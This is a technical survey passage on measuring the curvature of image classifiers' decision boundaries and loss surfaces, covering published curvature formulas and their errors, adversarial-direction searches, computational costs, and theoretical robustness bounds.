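The matrix P removes the part of a vector perpendicular to the boundary and leaves the tangent part unchanged. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of s on the tangent directions, and the mean curvature is their average. For F = R² − a² − b² in a space of three pixel values a, b and c, the boundary is a cylinder. Its principal curvatures are −1/R around the cylinder and 0 along it, so its mean curvature is −1/(2R). Positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the mean, as they can in a trace.

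Moosavi Dezfooli estimates the mean of the principal curvatures by averaging vᵀPH_F Pv/‖∇F‖ over random unit vectors v, a method similar to Hutchinson's estimator. The thesis gives this average as the sum of the principal curvatures divided by n − 1. The exact divisor is n, because the random vectors also have a component along the normal, but for a CIFAR-10 image the two divisors differ by only one part in 3,072.

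A second shortcut in the thesis, which matters more, is to evaluate the same expression at the image itself instead of searching for the boundary. This gives the curvature of the surface on which F has the same value as at the image, which may differ from the curvature of the boundary. If the image lies halfway between the centre and the surface of the ball, the shortcut gives −2/R instead of −1/R.

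For theoretical work, Moosavi Dezfooli uses a broader definition. Each boundary point has two balls, one for each side of the boundary. Each is the largest ball that touches the boundary at that point and fits inside the region on its side. The curvature of the whole boundary is 1 divided by the smallest radius among all these balls. It can be large even if every principal curvature is zero. For example, if the correct class fills the space between two flat, parallel walls 2 units apart, the largest ball that fits between them has radius 1, so the curvature by this definition is 1. The thesis does not calculate this quantity for real networks because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions.

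### The published formulas

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied how the boundaries of networks with random weights bend as layers are added. They took the principal curvatures from the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix PH_F P/‖∇F‖. Their formula for the projector, P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ (written with G in place of F), is correct because the gradient in it is, as they state, the unit normal.

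Fawzi and colleagues, and Moosavi Dezfooli, give the same projector, P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without stating that ∇F is normalised. As written, it removes the normal component only if ‖∇F‖ = 1. If the gradient has length 3, P multiplies the normal by 1 − 9 = −8, and the second derivative along the normal enters the result with a weight of 64. Both describe P as the projection onto the tangent space, so they may well have normalised the gradient in practice.

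Both also describe the principal curvatures as the "nonzero eigenvalues" of the matrix. This is slightly wrong, because a flat tangent direction also has an eigenvalue of zero, and only the zero for the normal direction should be dropped. Dropping every zero would remove the cylinder's flat direction and double its mean curvature.

An earlier chapter of the thesis uses P H_F P without dividing by ‖∇F‖. At a single point, this gives the right principal directions but multiplies the curvatures by ‖∇F‖. The chapter averages this matrix over many images to find directions in which the boundary is often curved, so images with larger gradients get more weight.

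Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, take a different route through the implicit function theorem. If F changes along the last pixel axis at a boundary point, the theorem allows the last pixel value to be written, near that point, as a function g of the others. The boundary is then the graph of g. The slopes of g are ∂ᵢg = −∂ᵢF/∂ₙF, and differentiating again gives its matrix of second derivatives, H_g. The shape operator is

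s = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H_g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²).

The factors containing ∇g correct for the slope of the graph. The result is an (n − 1) × (n − 1) matrix, with one row and one column for each tangent direction.

The two routes give the same curvature for a circle of radius 5. At the point (3, 4), F = 25 − a² − b² has a gradient of length 10 and second derivatives of −2, so κ = −0.2. Solving for b gives g(a) = √(25 − a²), with a slope of −0.75 and a second derivative of −0.39. Dividing 0.39 by the slant factor, (1 + 0.75²)^1.5 = 1.95, again gives a magnitude of 0.2. The two routes agree for any smooth boundary with a nonzero gradient. Rotating the axes so that the last one points along ∇F makes the slopes of g zero, and s reduces to the tangent part of H_F divided by ‖∇F‖.

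| Source | What it computes | Result if applied as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Poole and colleagues | PH_F P/‖∇F‖, unit normal in P | the principal curvatures and one extra zero |
| Fawzi and colleagues; Moosavi Dezfooli, chapter on decision regions | PH_F P/‖∇F‖, gradient in P not normalised | correct only if ‖∇F‖ = 1 |
| Moosavi Dezfooli, chapter on universal perturbations | PH_F P | correct directions, curvatures scaled by ‖∇F‖ |
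| Paiton and colleagues | shape operator of the graph of g | the principal curvatures, with a sign that depends on the axes |

The sign given to curvature can be inconsistent even within a single source. Poole and colleagues describe positive curvature as bending towards the gradient, but their formula gives a positive value for bending away from it. In the thesis chapter on universal perturbations (single changes that fool a network on most images), a boundary that wraps round the image has positive curvature, but under the next chapter's formula the same shape has negative curvature.

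Paiton and colleagues define positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", but their general derivation has a minus sign that reverses this. They also say that curvature at the closest boundary point can be positive only if the radius of curvature there exceeds the distance to the boundary. This holds for a boundary that wraps round the image but not for one that bulges towards it. Their graph formula gives the circle a curvature of +0.2 at (3, 4) and −0.2 at (3, −4), because the last axis points out of the circle at the first point and into it at the second. The sign is meaningful only if the program points that axis to the same side of the boundary everywhere.

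### The sphere test

Paiton and colleagues tested the formulas on F(x) = ‖x‖², whose level surface at radius r is a sphere with all principal curvatures of size 1/r. For nine combinations of dimension and radius, they report the average absolute difference between 1/r and the values each formula returned. Of the three formulas, only theirs was correct to within rounding error. The table gives five of the nine cases, along with the error that a hand calculation predicts for each formula.

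| Dimensions n | Radius r | Poole formula, reported | Poole formula, by hand: 1/(nr) | Unnormalised formula, reported | Unnormalised formula, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 150,000 | 1,592 |

Paiton and colleagues conclude that projecting the Hessian cannot give the curvature of a decision boundary. They argue that the earlier formulas use the wrong normal and return n values for a surface with only n − 1 principal curvatures. They write that the errors often reach several orders of magnitude, though they allow that the values in the earlier papers may be correct for the situations studied there.

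The arithmetic does not support that conclusion for the Poole formula. Here H_F is 2I and the gradient has length 2r, so PH_F P/‖∇F‖ equals P/r. Its eigenvalues are 1/r for each of the n − 1 tangent directions, which is exactly right, and 0 for the normal. Paiton and colleagues averaged over every eigenvalue that a formula returned, on the grounds that all should equal 1/r, so they counted the extra zero as an error of 1/r. Averaged over n eigenvalues, this error is 1/(nr), which matches the reported error in all nine cases. The average error shrinks as the dimension grows, and with 3,072 pixel values it would be 0.03% of the true curvature.

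On a sphere, the unnormalised formula fails because the gradient has length 2r, which makes the eigenvalue along the normal (1 − 4r²)²/r instead of 0. The other eigenvalues are still correct, and the average error is |16r³ − 8r|/n. At r = 0.5, the gradient has length 1 and the eigenvalue along the normal is correctly 0. In a real network, H_F usually mixes the normal with the tangent directions, so the faulty projector can change every eigenvalue.

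The reported errors for this formula are even larger. They match |16nr³ − 8r| in all nine cases, if the printed digits were truncated rather than rounded. This error would result from subtracting the single number ∇Fᵀ∇F from every entry of the identity matrix, instead of subtracting the n × n matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ as the formula requires. This mistake is easy to make in numerical code because transposing a one-dimensional array often does nothing. Checking the published code could show whether it happened.

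The sphere is also too simple to test the new method thoroughly. The correct second derivative of g is

∂²ᵢⱼg = −[∂²ᵢⱼF + ∂²ᵢₙF ∂ⱼg + ∂²ⱼₙF ∂ᵢg + ∂²ₙₙF ∂ᵢg ∂ⱼg] / ∂ₙF.

The second term in the paper's version contains ∂²ⱼₙF instead of ∂²ᵢₙF, which makes the matrix asymmetric, although a matrix of second derivatives must be symmetric here. Testing the formula on a sphere would not expose the mistake, because the sphere's mixed second derivatives are all zero. The mistake also has no effect if the last axis is first rotated onto the gradient, because the slopes of g are then zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest a rotation for numerical stability and report that their code was also accurate on other known functions, so this may be only a misprint.

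One further comparison used the product of the principal curvatures of a hyperboloid. The hyperboloid was the graph of a function over all n pixel values, which has n principal curvatures, whereas the Poole formula is meant for level surfaces. The formula gives an extra zero, which makes any such product zero, so an error in this test does not count against the formula as a measure of decision boundary curvature.

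### Searching for adversarial directions

To measure curvature where attacks act, Paiton and colleagues look for many directions in which the boundary lies close to one image. For each direction, an optimiser searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. The first term falls as the loss rises, and the second favours short perturbations. A binary search sets the weight c. The optimiser must also make the network mislabel the image, keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and keep δ perpendicular to all the perturbations it has already found.

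The first perturbation approximates the shortest route to the boundary, and each later one approximates the shortest route perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The optimiser can miss a shorter perturbation, so the lengths it finds are upper limits on the true distances. Paiton and colleagues stopped after 50 perturbations for each of 100 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They measured curvature on 50 of these images, using ten directions per image.

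Success in such a search is evidence that the boundary is curved. If two classes met at a flat boundary, the shortest perturbation would be perpendicular to it, and every later one, being orthogonal to the first, would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With ten classes, there would be nine flat boundaries, so the search could find at most nine perturbations. A search that finds 50 must have met curved boundaries, unless the pixel limits or an imprecise first solution tilted the early perturbations away from perpendicular.

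To locate the boundary between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them and ran a binary search along each. The search starts with a correctly labelled point and a mislabelled one, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. The random sampling adds little noise. For one image and a 50-dimensional subspace, ten repetitions gave an average distance to the boundary of 0.0933, with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

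A more serious limitation is that they kept only the boundary points within the pixel limits. At least 40% of the sampled directions gave such a point for the naturally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The discarded points were probably more distant, so the reported distances may be too short. The problem is worse for handwritten digits because many of their pixels are already at a limit. For the naturally trained digit network, 90% of the boundary points in a six-dimensional subspace lay outside the limits.

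### Why clipping spoils perpendicular directions

Many attack programs enforce the pixel limits by clipping, which resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Clipping changes some components of a perturbation but not others, which changes its direction. For example, in an image with two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.5, the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are perpendicular. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping changes the perturbations to (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.3), which are 143° apart.

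On a black background, the angles between perturbations shrink instead. A black pixel cannot get darker, so clipping removes every negative change, and any two perturbations then point partly in the same direction. If the whole image were black and the changes were small, independent Gaussian values, the typical angle would fall from 90° to about 71°.

Paiton and colleagues checked two earlier methods on 100 handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) had counted perpendicular adversarial directions, and He and colleagues (2018) had measured distances to the boundary along 784 random perpendicular directions. Both clipped the perturbed images to the pixel limits before passing them to the network. After clipping, no pair of directions in either method was exactly perpendicular. The clipped directions may still be independent, so a count of them may still be roughly right. But they no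 longer cover the space evenly, and distances measured along them do not describe the intended subspace. Paiton and colleagues use an optimiser that enforces both the pixel limits and the right angles during the search, so the images don't need clipping afterwards.

### Curvature within a subspace

The curvature within the span of m perpendicular unit tangent vectors, u₁ to uₘ, comes from an m × m matrix whose entry in row k and column l is uₖᵀs(uₗ). Paiton and colleagues call this matrix the pullback of the shape operator and write it as PsPᵀ, where the rows of P are the m vectors. (This P is not the projector used above.) The largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix are the largest and smallest curvatures in the subspace, and all its eigenvalues lie within the range of the full set of principal curvatures.

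The directions used to measure curvature must be tangent to the decision boundary. This condition is met almost automatically at the point where the first and shortest perturbation reaches the boundary. That perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there, and all later ones are perpendicular to the first, so they lie along the boundary. At other boundary points, one must first remove the component of each direction that is normal to the boundary.

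Paiton and colleagues compare adversarial subspaces with random ones. A random subspace tends to miss strong bending confined to a few directions. For example, if one principal curvature is −8 and the other 3,070 are zero, the average curvature along a random tangent direction is only −0.0026.

### Networks that have second derivatives

All these formulas need the second derivatives of F, which are zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) therefore describes the boundary's curvature as "everywhere either zero or undefined". The paper uses "principal curvature" in a relaxed sense. It fixes one set of perpendicular axes for the whole image space, then averages the curvature along each axis's tangent component over a set of sample points. This average describes how the boundary tends to bend along an axis, but it need not equal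 a principal curvature at any single point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid zero curvature values by comparing gradients a finite distance apart, but they then have to choose that distance. Paiton and colleagues instead trained their networks with the ELU activation, which returns z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones. They report that this had little effect on accuracy, both on unmodified images and under attack. They call ELU twice differentiable, which is true everywhere except at zero, where its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. An exact formula therefore gives a nonzero curvature at almost every boundary point, without requiring a step size. However, these values describe the ELU network at a point, and a ReLU network of the same design could have a different boundary.

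## What the measurements cost in computation

Every curvature measurement described so far is computed from gradients and Hessian-vector products, so one gradient is a convenient unit of computation. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, which gives the loss, and a backward pass, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value at once.

### From one direction to the full matrix

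Measuring the curvature along one direction with finite differences takes two gradients, one at the image and one a step h away. Each further direction adds only one, because the gradient at the image can be reused, so ten random directions take 11 gradients. Power iteration adds one gradient per round, and the number of rounds depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the next. The earlier example, with eigenvalues of 8 and 4, needed ten rounds. If the eigenvalues were 8 and 7, reaching the same accuracy would take 52.

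Computing the full Hessian takes one Hessian-vector product per pixel value. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) gives the same count for exact derivatives, with d gradient computations for a d × d Hessian. The last column below assumes that an exact product takes as much computation as two to three gradients, which roughly matches benchmarks.

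| Measurement on one image | Products | Gradients, by finite differences | Cost in gradients, by exact products |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Ten random probes | 10 | 11 | 20–30 |
| Largest eigenvalue, 30 rounds | 30 | 31 | 60–90 |
| Full matrix, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,100–9,200 |
| Full matrix, 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 150,529 | 300,000–450,000 |

At four bytes per entry, the CIFAR-10 matrix takes about 38 MB. The larger image has 49 times as many pixel values, so its matrix takes 49² = 2,401 times the memory, or about 91 GB. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would still take about 45 GB. The time needed to compute all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the dimension, so it is about 118,000 times as long for the larger image. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives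 this quadratic storage and cubic computation as the reason few people use second-order methods.

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) calls computing the input Hessian "computationally infeasible". That is fair for a training loop but too strong for a single measurement. The handwritten digits used in the paper have 784 pixels, so one matrix takes 784 Hessian-vector products and 2.5 MB. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix takes 3,073 gradients, about 6% of what one epoch (one pass through the 50,000 training images) requires. The matrix for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image takes about 12% of the computation in an epoch on that dataset's 1.27 million images. Memory is the harder limit at that size. Lanczos avoids it by storing one 0.6 MB vector per round, but it finds only part of the spectrum.

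### What an exact product costs in practice

Automatic differentiation can run in reverse or forward mode. Reverse mode, the usual backward pass, stores the intermediate values of a computation and works back from the output. Forward mode computes the values and their derivatives along one chosen direction together. A program can compute the Hessian-vector product Hv by differentiating the slope ∇ℓᵀv with another backward pass (reverse-over-reverse). It can also run the gradient computation once in forward mode along v (forward-over-reverse), which returns both the gradient and Hv and stores less than reverse-over-reverse.

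In theory, either way of computing a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts tested this on an Nvidia A100 processor with 40 GB of memory, using batches of 128 inputs and 90 runs per computation. With the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient for an image network (ResNet34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With PyTorch 2.1.1, the ResNet34 results were similar, but a product took four to five times as long as a gradient for the other two networks, and forward-over-reverse was unexpectedly the slower mode. The benchmark attributes this to PyTorch's tools for combining the two modes, which were new and did not yet work with its compiler. Memory limits also meant removing the batch-normalisation layers from the PyTorch ResNet34 and shrinking the transformer's images to 96 × 96. All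 these derivatives are with respect to the weights. The ratio should be similar for derivatives with respect to pixels, although the benchmark does not test it.

*Rod Flow* (2026) still puts the computation for a forward-over-reverse product in PyTorch at roughly twice that of a gradient, with memory use that grows only linearly with the number of variables.

The evidence conflicts on which differentiation mode uses the least memory. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes forward-over-reverse as often the most memory-efficient choice, because it does not store the activations of the inner backward pass. *Sound Matching an Analogue Levelling Amplifier Using the Newton-Raphson Method* (2025) measured full Hessians for an audio model in PyTorch, where the older reverse-over-reverse routine used 1,066 MB and took 26.5 milliseconds. In the newer module, the same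 mode used 2,358 MB, forward-over-reverse used 3,534 MB, and the worst combination used 6,306 MB and took 64.7 milliseconds. The paper suggests that its own handling of forward gradients may be the cause. Since memory use for the same matrix varied about sixfold, a small timed trial is worthwhile before planning a large measurement.

Taylor mode automatic differentiation measures curvature without a backward pass. It sends the straight path x + tv through the network and tracks, at every layer, the value and its first and second derivatives with respect to t. The second derivative of the loss is vᵀHv. To compute the trace of H exactly, a program does this along each of the n pixel axes and adds the results, so it carries 1 + 2n vectors through every layer. Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues (2025) observed in *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* that each layer acts linearly on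 the incoming second derivatives, so the program can add these up early and carry only their sum. This reduces the count to n + 2 vectors, or 3,074 instead of 6,145 for a CIFAR-10 image. With ten random probes, the program carries 12 vectors instead of 21.

On a five-layer network with 50 inputs, plain Taylor mode was 50% slower than nested backpropagation, while the forward Laplacian, which is the collapsed method applied to the trace, was about twice as fast. Dangel and colleagues had physics equations in mind, and the method is less useful for adversarial examples. It speeds up the computation of tr(H), in which positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, but estimating tr(H²) from the length of Hv and finding an eigenvector both still require the whole vector Hv.

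### A shortcut for ReLU networks

The shortcut uses the exact Hessian inside a linear region, H = JᵀAJ, where J holds the K logit gradients and A = diag(p) − ppᵀ for softmax probabilities p. Computing J takes one forward pass and K backward passes, one per logit, which leaves a K × K eigenvalue problem to solve.

Let √p be the list of square roots of the probabilities and let B = diag(√p) − p√pᵀ. Multiplying out gives BBᵀ = A, so H = (JᵀB)(JᵀB)ᵀ. Reversing the order of the two factors leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so H shares them with the K × K matrix

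M = BᵀJJᵀB.

If w is an eigenvector of M with a nonzero eigenvalue, then JᵀBw is an eigenvector of H with the same eigenvalue. If the three logit gradients are perpendicular and have length 1, JJᵀ is the identity matrix. With cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the eigenvalues of M are then 0.37, 0.12 and 0. H has no other eigenvalues, however many pixels the image contains.

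For CIFAR-10, computing the Jacobian J of the logits takes ten backward passes and 123 KB, while building the full Hessian takes 3,072 Hessian-vector products and 38 MB. Estimating the trace with ten random probes takes about as much computation as computing J and can leave an error of 45%. Power iteration with exact products uses the same amount after five rounds. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, computing J takes 1,000 backward passes and about 600 MB. Building the full Hessian would take more, but power iteration takes less computation if only the largest eigenvalue matters. Curvature along a single direction v needs no backward pass. One forward-mode sweep gives the slopes of the logits along v, and their probability-weighted variance is the curvature.

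The shortcut misses the change in the logits' gradients from one linear region to the next. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) counted how often an attack causes such changes in a small CIFAR-10 network. An FGSM step with a limit of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off. It also changed which input was the largest, and was therefore passed on, in 20.60% of the max-pooling units.

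The effect of the switching depends on the network. When Lee and Chandrakasan retried failed attacks with smooth substitutes for these units in the backward pass, accuracy usually fell by about one percentage point or less. But for a wide residual network trained on photographs of house numbers, accuracy under FGSM fell from 49.7% to 39.7%. Finite differences detect the switches if h is as long as the attack, but then the shortcut no longer applies.

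### How cost limits the evidence

The random-probe estimate takes little enough computation to run on whole training sets. Garg and colleagues applied it to all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images after each of 300 epochs, and to 1.27 million ImageNet images after every fourth of 200 epochs. At 11 gradients per image, measuring took about 11 times as many gradients as training on CIFAR-100, and nearly three times as many on ImageNet. The weights stay fixed during a measurement, so the work can run in parallel. Garg and colleagues stopped at ten probes because adding more improved the results only very slightly.

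Measurements of the decision boundary are far smaller in scale. Paiton and colleagues measured its curvature for a ResNet-50 on 50 CIFAR-10 images, with ten adversarial directions per image. (They report 50 boundary points in their main text, but one point per direction would make 500.) For the larger WideResNet-70-16, they reduced the experiment to 10 images and eight-dimensional subspaces, citing the computation required.

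Part of that computation is the search for adversarial directions, and the rest is the second derivatives. Their formula uses every second derivative of F, the difference between two logits. This takes 3,072 Hessian-vector products per boundary point, or about 154,000 for 50 points and 1.5 million for 500. Plotting all the principal curvatures, as they do for the ResNet-50, requires all of these products. Measuring the curvature within a subspace of ten tangent directions takes only ten products per point, which give every entry of the ten-by-ten matrix. Once the directions were known, they could probably have measured subspace curvature at many more points.

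Averaging over 10 images instead of 50 makes the random error about 2.2 times as large, if the images vary equally in both cases. The number of networks limits the results more, because Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network only once. They justify this with digit networks trained from five random starts, for which the search found similar numbers of adversarial directions and perturbations of similar length. This is reassuring about distances, but it is weaker evidence of how curvature varies between CIFAR-10 networks.

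### Curvature inside the training loop

A training method that uses curvature must compute it for every image in every update, so even tens of Hessian-vector products per image are too many. The method should need less computation than adversarial training, in which an N-step PGD attack requires N gradient computations before the weight update. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, and later comparisons often use ten.

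The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compares the gradients at two points, which takes two backward passes. Training takes more computation than that, because differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights means differentiating both gradients again. If each gradient then takes two to three times as much computation, as for an exact Hessian-vector product, the total is equivalent to four to six gradients. A ten-step attack and its weight update take 11.

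Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, avoid the extra differentiation by using curvature only to choose a perturbation v, and then penalising the rise in the loss at x + v. To find v, they maximise the second-order approximation to the loss with the Frank-Wolfe method. At each iteration, the method linearises the approximation at the current v, finds the perturbation within the limit that maximises this linear function, and moves v part of the way towards it.

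Each iteration needs ∇ℓ(x) + Hv. The program computes ∇ℓ(x) once and reuses it. A forward difference adds one gradient per iteration, at x + hv, so N iterations take N + 1 forward-backward passes. A central difference adds two, at x + hv and x − hv, so N iterations take 2N + 1. With N = 3, the totals are 4 and 7, against 10 for a ten-step attack. The central version therefore needs as many passes as Mądry and colleagues' standard seven-step attack. However, with batches of 512 images, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts saw little difference in training time between the two versions, because the hardware can process both displaced images in parallel.

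Other second-order methods need much more computation. Mustafa and colleagues estimate a separate largest curvature for each pairing of the correct class with another class, using ten steps per pairing. That makes 90 steps per image with ten classes and 990 with a hundred, and each step takes about as much computation as a backpropagation. They tested the method only on small grey images of digits and clothing. Qian and colleagues approximate H⁻¹∇ℓ with a subspace of about one-twentieth of the image's dimension. Taken literally, this means about 154 products for each attack step on a CIFAR-10 image, which is many times the computation of a whole ten-step PGD attack.

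One round of power iteration is far too few to measure an eigenvalue reliably, but the resulting direction can still strengthen an attack. Lee and Chandrakasan ran one round, which takes two backward passes, and used the direction as the starting point for PGD. They tested this on a network they had trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which made attacks slow to succeed. Five-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 7.11%. With the new starting point and the same total number of backward passes, PGD reduced it to 4.82%.

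### Which budget answers which question

One CIFAR-10 training epoch takes about 50,000 gradients. The table shows how many images a researcher could measure for that price.

| Question | Measurement | Gradients per image | Images per epoch's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss bend along this attack, over the distance of the attack? | Gradients at the image and at the adversarial example | 2 | 25,000 |
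| Which images have strongly curved surroundings? | Ten random probes | 11 | 4,500 |
| How strong is the sharpest bend in any direction? | Power iteration, 30 rounds | 31 | 1,600 |
| What is the exact spectrum of a ReLU network's loss? | Ten backward passes and a 10 × 10 matrix | at most 10 | at least 5,000 |
| What is the full spectrum for a smooth network, or at a finite step? | One product per pixel value | 3,073 or more | at most 16 |

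The measurement that needs the least computation is also the most direct test of whether adversarial directions are curved. Repeating it at five values of h takes six gradients per image, so measuring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take little more computation than one epoch of training.

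## What theory says about curvature and robustness

A steep slope and a strong bend are separate routes to a small perturbation, so the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues is compatible with the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that robust networks are more linear. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the label changes, and that along some direction it has slope s and constant upward curvature k. An attacker who follows this direction needs a distance α with sα + ½kα² = c, which gives

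α = (√(s² + 2kc) − s)/k.

As the curvature approaches zero, this distance approaches c/s. If the slope is zero instead, the distance is √(2c/k). With c = 1, the distance is 0.1 for a slope of 10 with no curvature, and also for a curvature of 200 with no slope. Halving the distance requires doubling the slope in the first case and quadrupling the curvature in the second.

### Bounds on the smallest perturbation

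Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this calculation into bounds that cover every direction. They considered two classes and assumed that the loss near the image is exactly quadratic. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image, c the rise in loss that changes the label, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian (assumed nonnegative), and u its unit eigenvector. Let r* be the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

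For the lower bound, note that no direction has a slope above ‖g‖ or a curvature above ν. A perturbation of length α therefore raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Until this sum reaches c, the label cannot change, so

‖r*‖ ≥ (√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖)/ν.

For the upper bound, let the attacker follow u, or −u if the loss at first rises that way. The slope is then |gᵀu| and the curvature ν. The shortest perturbation can be no longer than this one:

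‖r*‖ ≤ (√((gᵀu)² + 2νc) − |gᵀu|)/ν.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found to be partly true of trained networks. The table gives both bounds for ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and gᵀu = 0.5.

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound on ‖r*‖ | Upper bound on ‖r*‖ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

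As the curvature ν increases, the shortest adversarial perturbation gets smaller, and the lower and upper bounds on its length converge because the slope matters less. Both bounds approach √(2c/ν), which is 0.14 when c = 1 and ν = 100. For the two-pixel loss used earlier, with c = 2, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.65, and the shortest perturbation has a length of 0.61.

The paper also gives simpler bounds, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ and c/|gᵀu|, which lose most of this information. With the values in the table, the simpler lower bound is already −1 at ν = 1, and the simpler upper bound is 2 for any curvature.

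### What the bounds hold fixed

The table varies only the curvature, but training also changes the gradient and the required rise in the loss. If a training method cut ν from 10 to 1 while raising ‖g‖ from 1 to 3, the lower bound would fall from 0.36 to 0.32, despite the much lower curvature. The theorem therefore cannot show, without further measurements, that a network is robust because its loss has low curvature.

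The lower bound suggests why penalising the gradient alone may improve robustness less than expected. At ν = 10, halving ‖g‖ raises the bound only from 0.36 to 0.40. With almost no curvature, the same change would double it.

The quadratic assumption fails badly when a network is confident. In the linear two-class model from the earlier sections with ‖w‖ = 1, the margin m equals the distance to the boundary. The gradient and top eigenvector both lie along w, so the two bounds coincide. At m = 1 they give 1.03, which is nearly right. At m = 10 they give 174 instead of 10, because the slope and curvature are almost zero at the image and grow on the way to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn of a related problem called gradient masking, in which small gradients can hinder gradient-based attacks while the network remains vulnerable.

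The bounds also require the label to change at a single loss value. With two classes, that value is ln 2, or 0.69, so the rise c cannot exceed 0.69 and the example's c = 1 is only illustrative. With ten classes, the label can change at any loss between 0.69 and 2.30, depending on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Results about the decision boundary avoid this problem by using the logit difference F, which is zero exactly where the two classes tie.

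### Random noise

An attacker perturbs an image in the worst direction for the classifier, while noise from a camera or a poor connection has a random direction. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi connects the two cases through "semi-random" noise, in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. His bounds on robustness depend on the curvature of the decision boundary, and they move from the random case to the adversarial case as m grows.

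A flat boundary shows why the dimension matters. If the boundary is at distance D from an image with n pixel values, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√n perpendicular to it. Random noise must therefore have a length of about D√n to cross the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 times the adversarial distance D. In a random subspace of m dimensions, the best direction has a perpendicular component of about √(m/n), so the required length falls to about D√(n/m). For CIFAR-10 with m = 100, this is about 5.5D.

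Because noise moves so far parallel to the boundary, even slight curvature can change how far it must travel to cross. With the adversarial distance D fixed at 1, the noise reaches a flat boundary after a distance of about 55. If the boundary curves around the image with a curvature of −0.01 along the noise direction, like a circle of radius 100, the noise reaches it after about 12. If the curvature is +0.01, the boundary bends away faster than the noise approaches it, and in this quadratic approximation the noise never reaches it.

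The flat estimate holds roughly when the size of the curvature times D is small compared with 2m/n. For purely random noise on CIFAR-10, 2m/n is about 0.00065. This is why Fawzi's guarantee of robustness to random noise applies only to classifiers whose curvature is within a limit.

### One perturbation for many images

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that small universal perturbations, which fool a network on most images, exist under either of two assumptions about the decision boundary. For simplicity, the paper sets every image's distance to the boundary to 1.

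Their first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat and that the perpendiculars from the images to their boundaries lie in a shared subspace of m dimensions. A random vector from this subspace has a component of about 1/√m along each perpendicular, so a length of order √m is enough to cross most of the boundaries. The exact statement is that some vector of length √(em)/δ fools the network on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, if one may add it to an image or subtract it. (Here e is 2.718.)

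For a linear classifier with ten classes, the perpendiculars to the decision boundary span m = 9 dimensions, and fooling 90% of images takes a perturbation of length at most 49. In the same flat model, random noise drawn from the whole space of CIFAR-10 images would need a length of about 440. In deep networks, however, the perpendiculars span more dimensions than there are classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model could not fully explain why universal perturbations are so small in practice.

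The second theorem replaces the shared perpendiculars with shared curvature. It assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary wraps round the image along most directions. (The paper calls this positive curvature; it is negative in the convention used here.) If the curvature there has a size of at least κ, a universal perturbation exists with a length of at most

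√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ.

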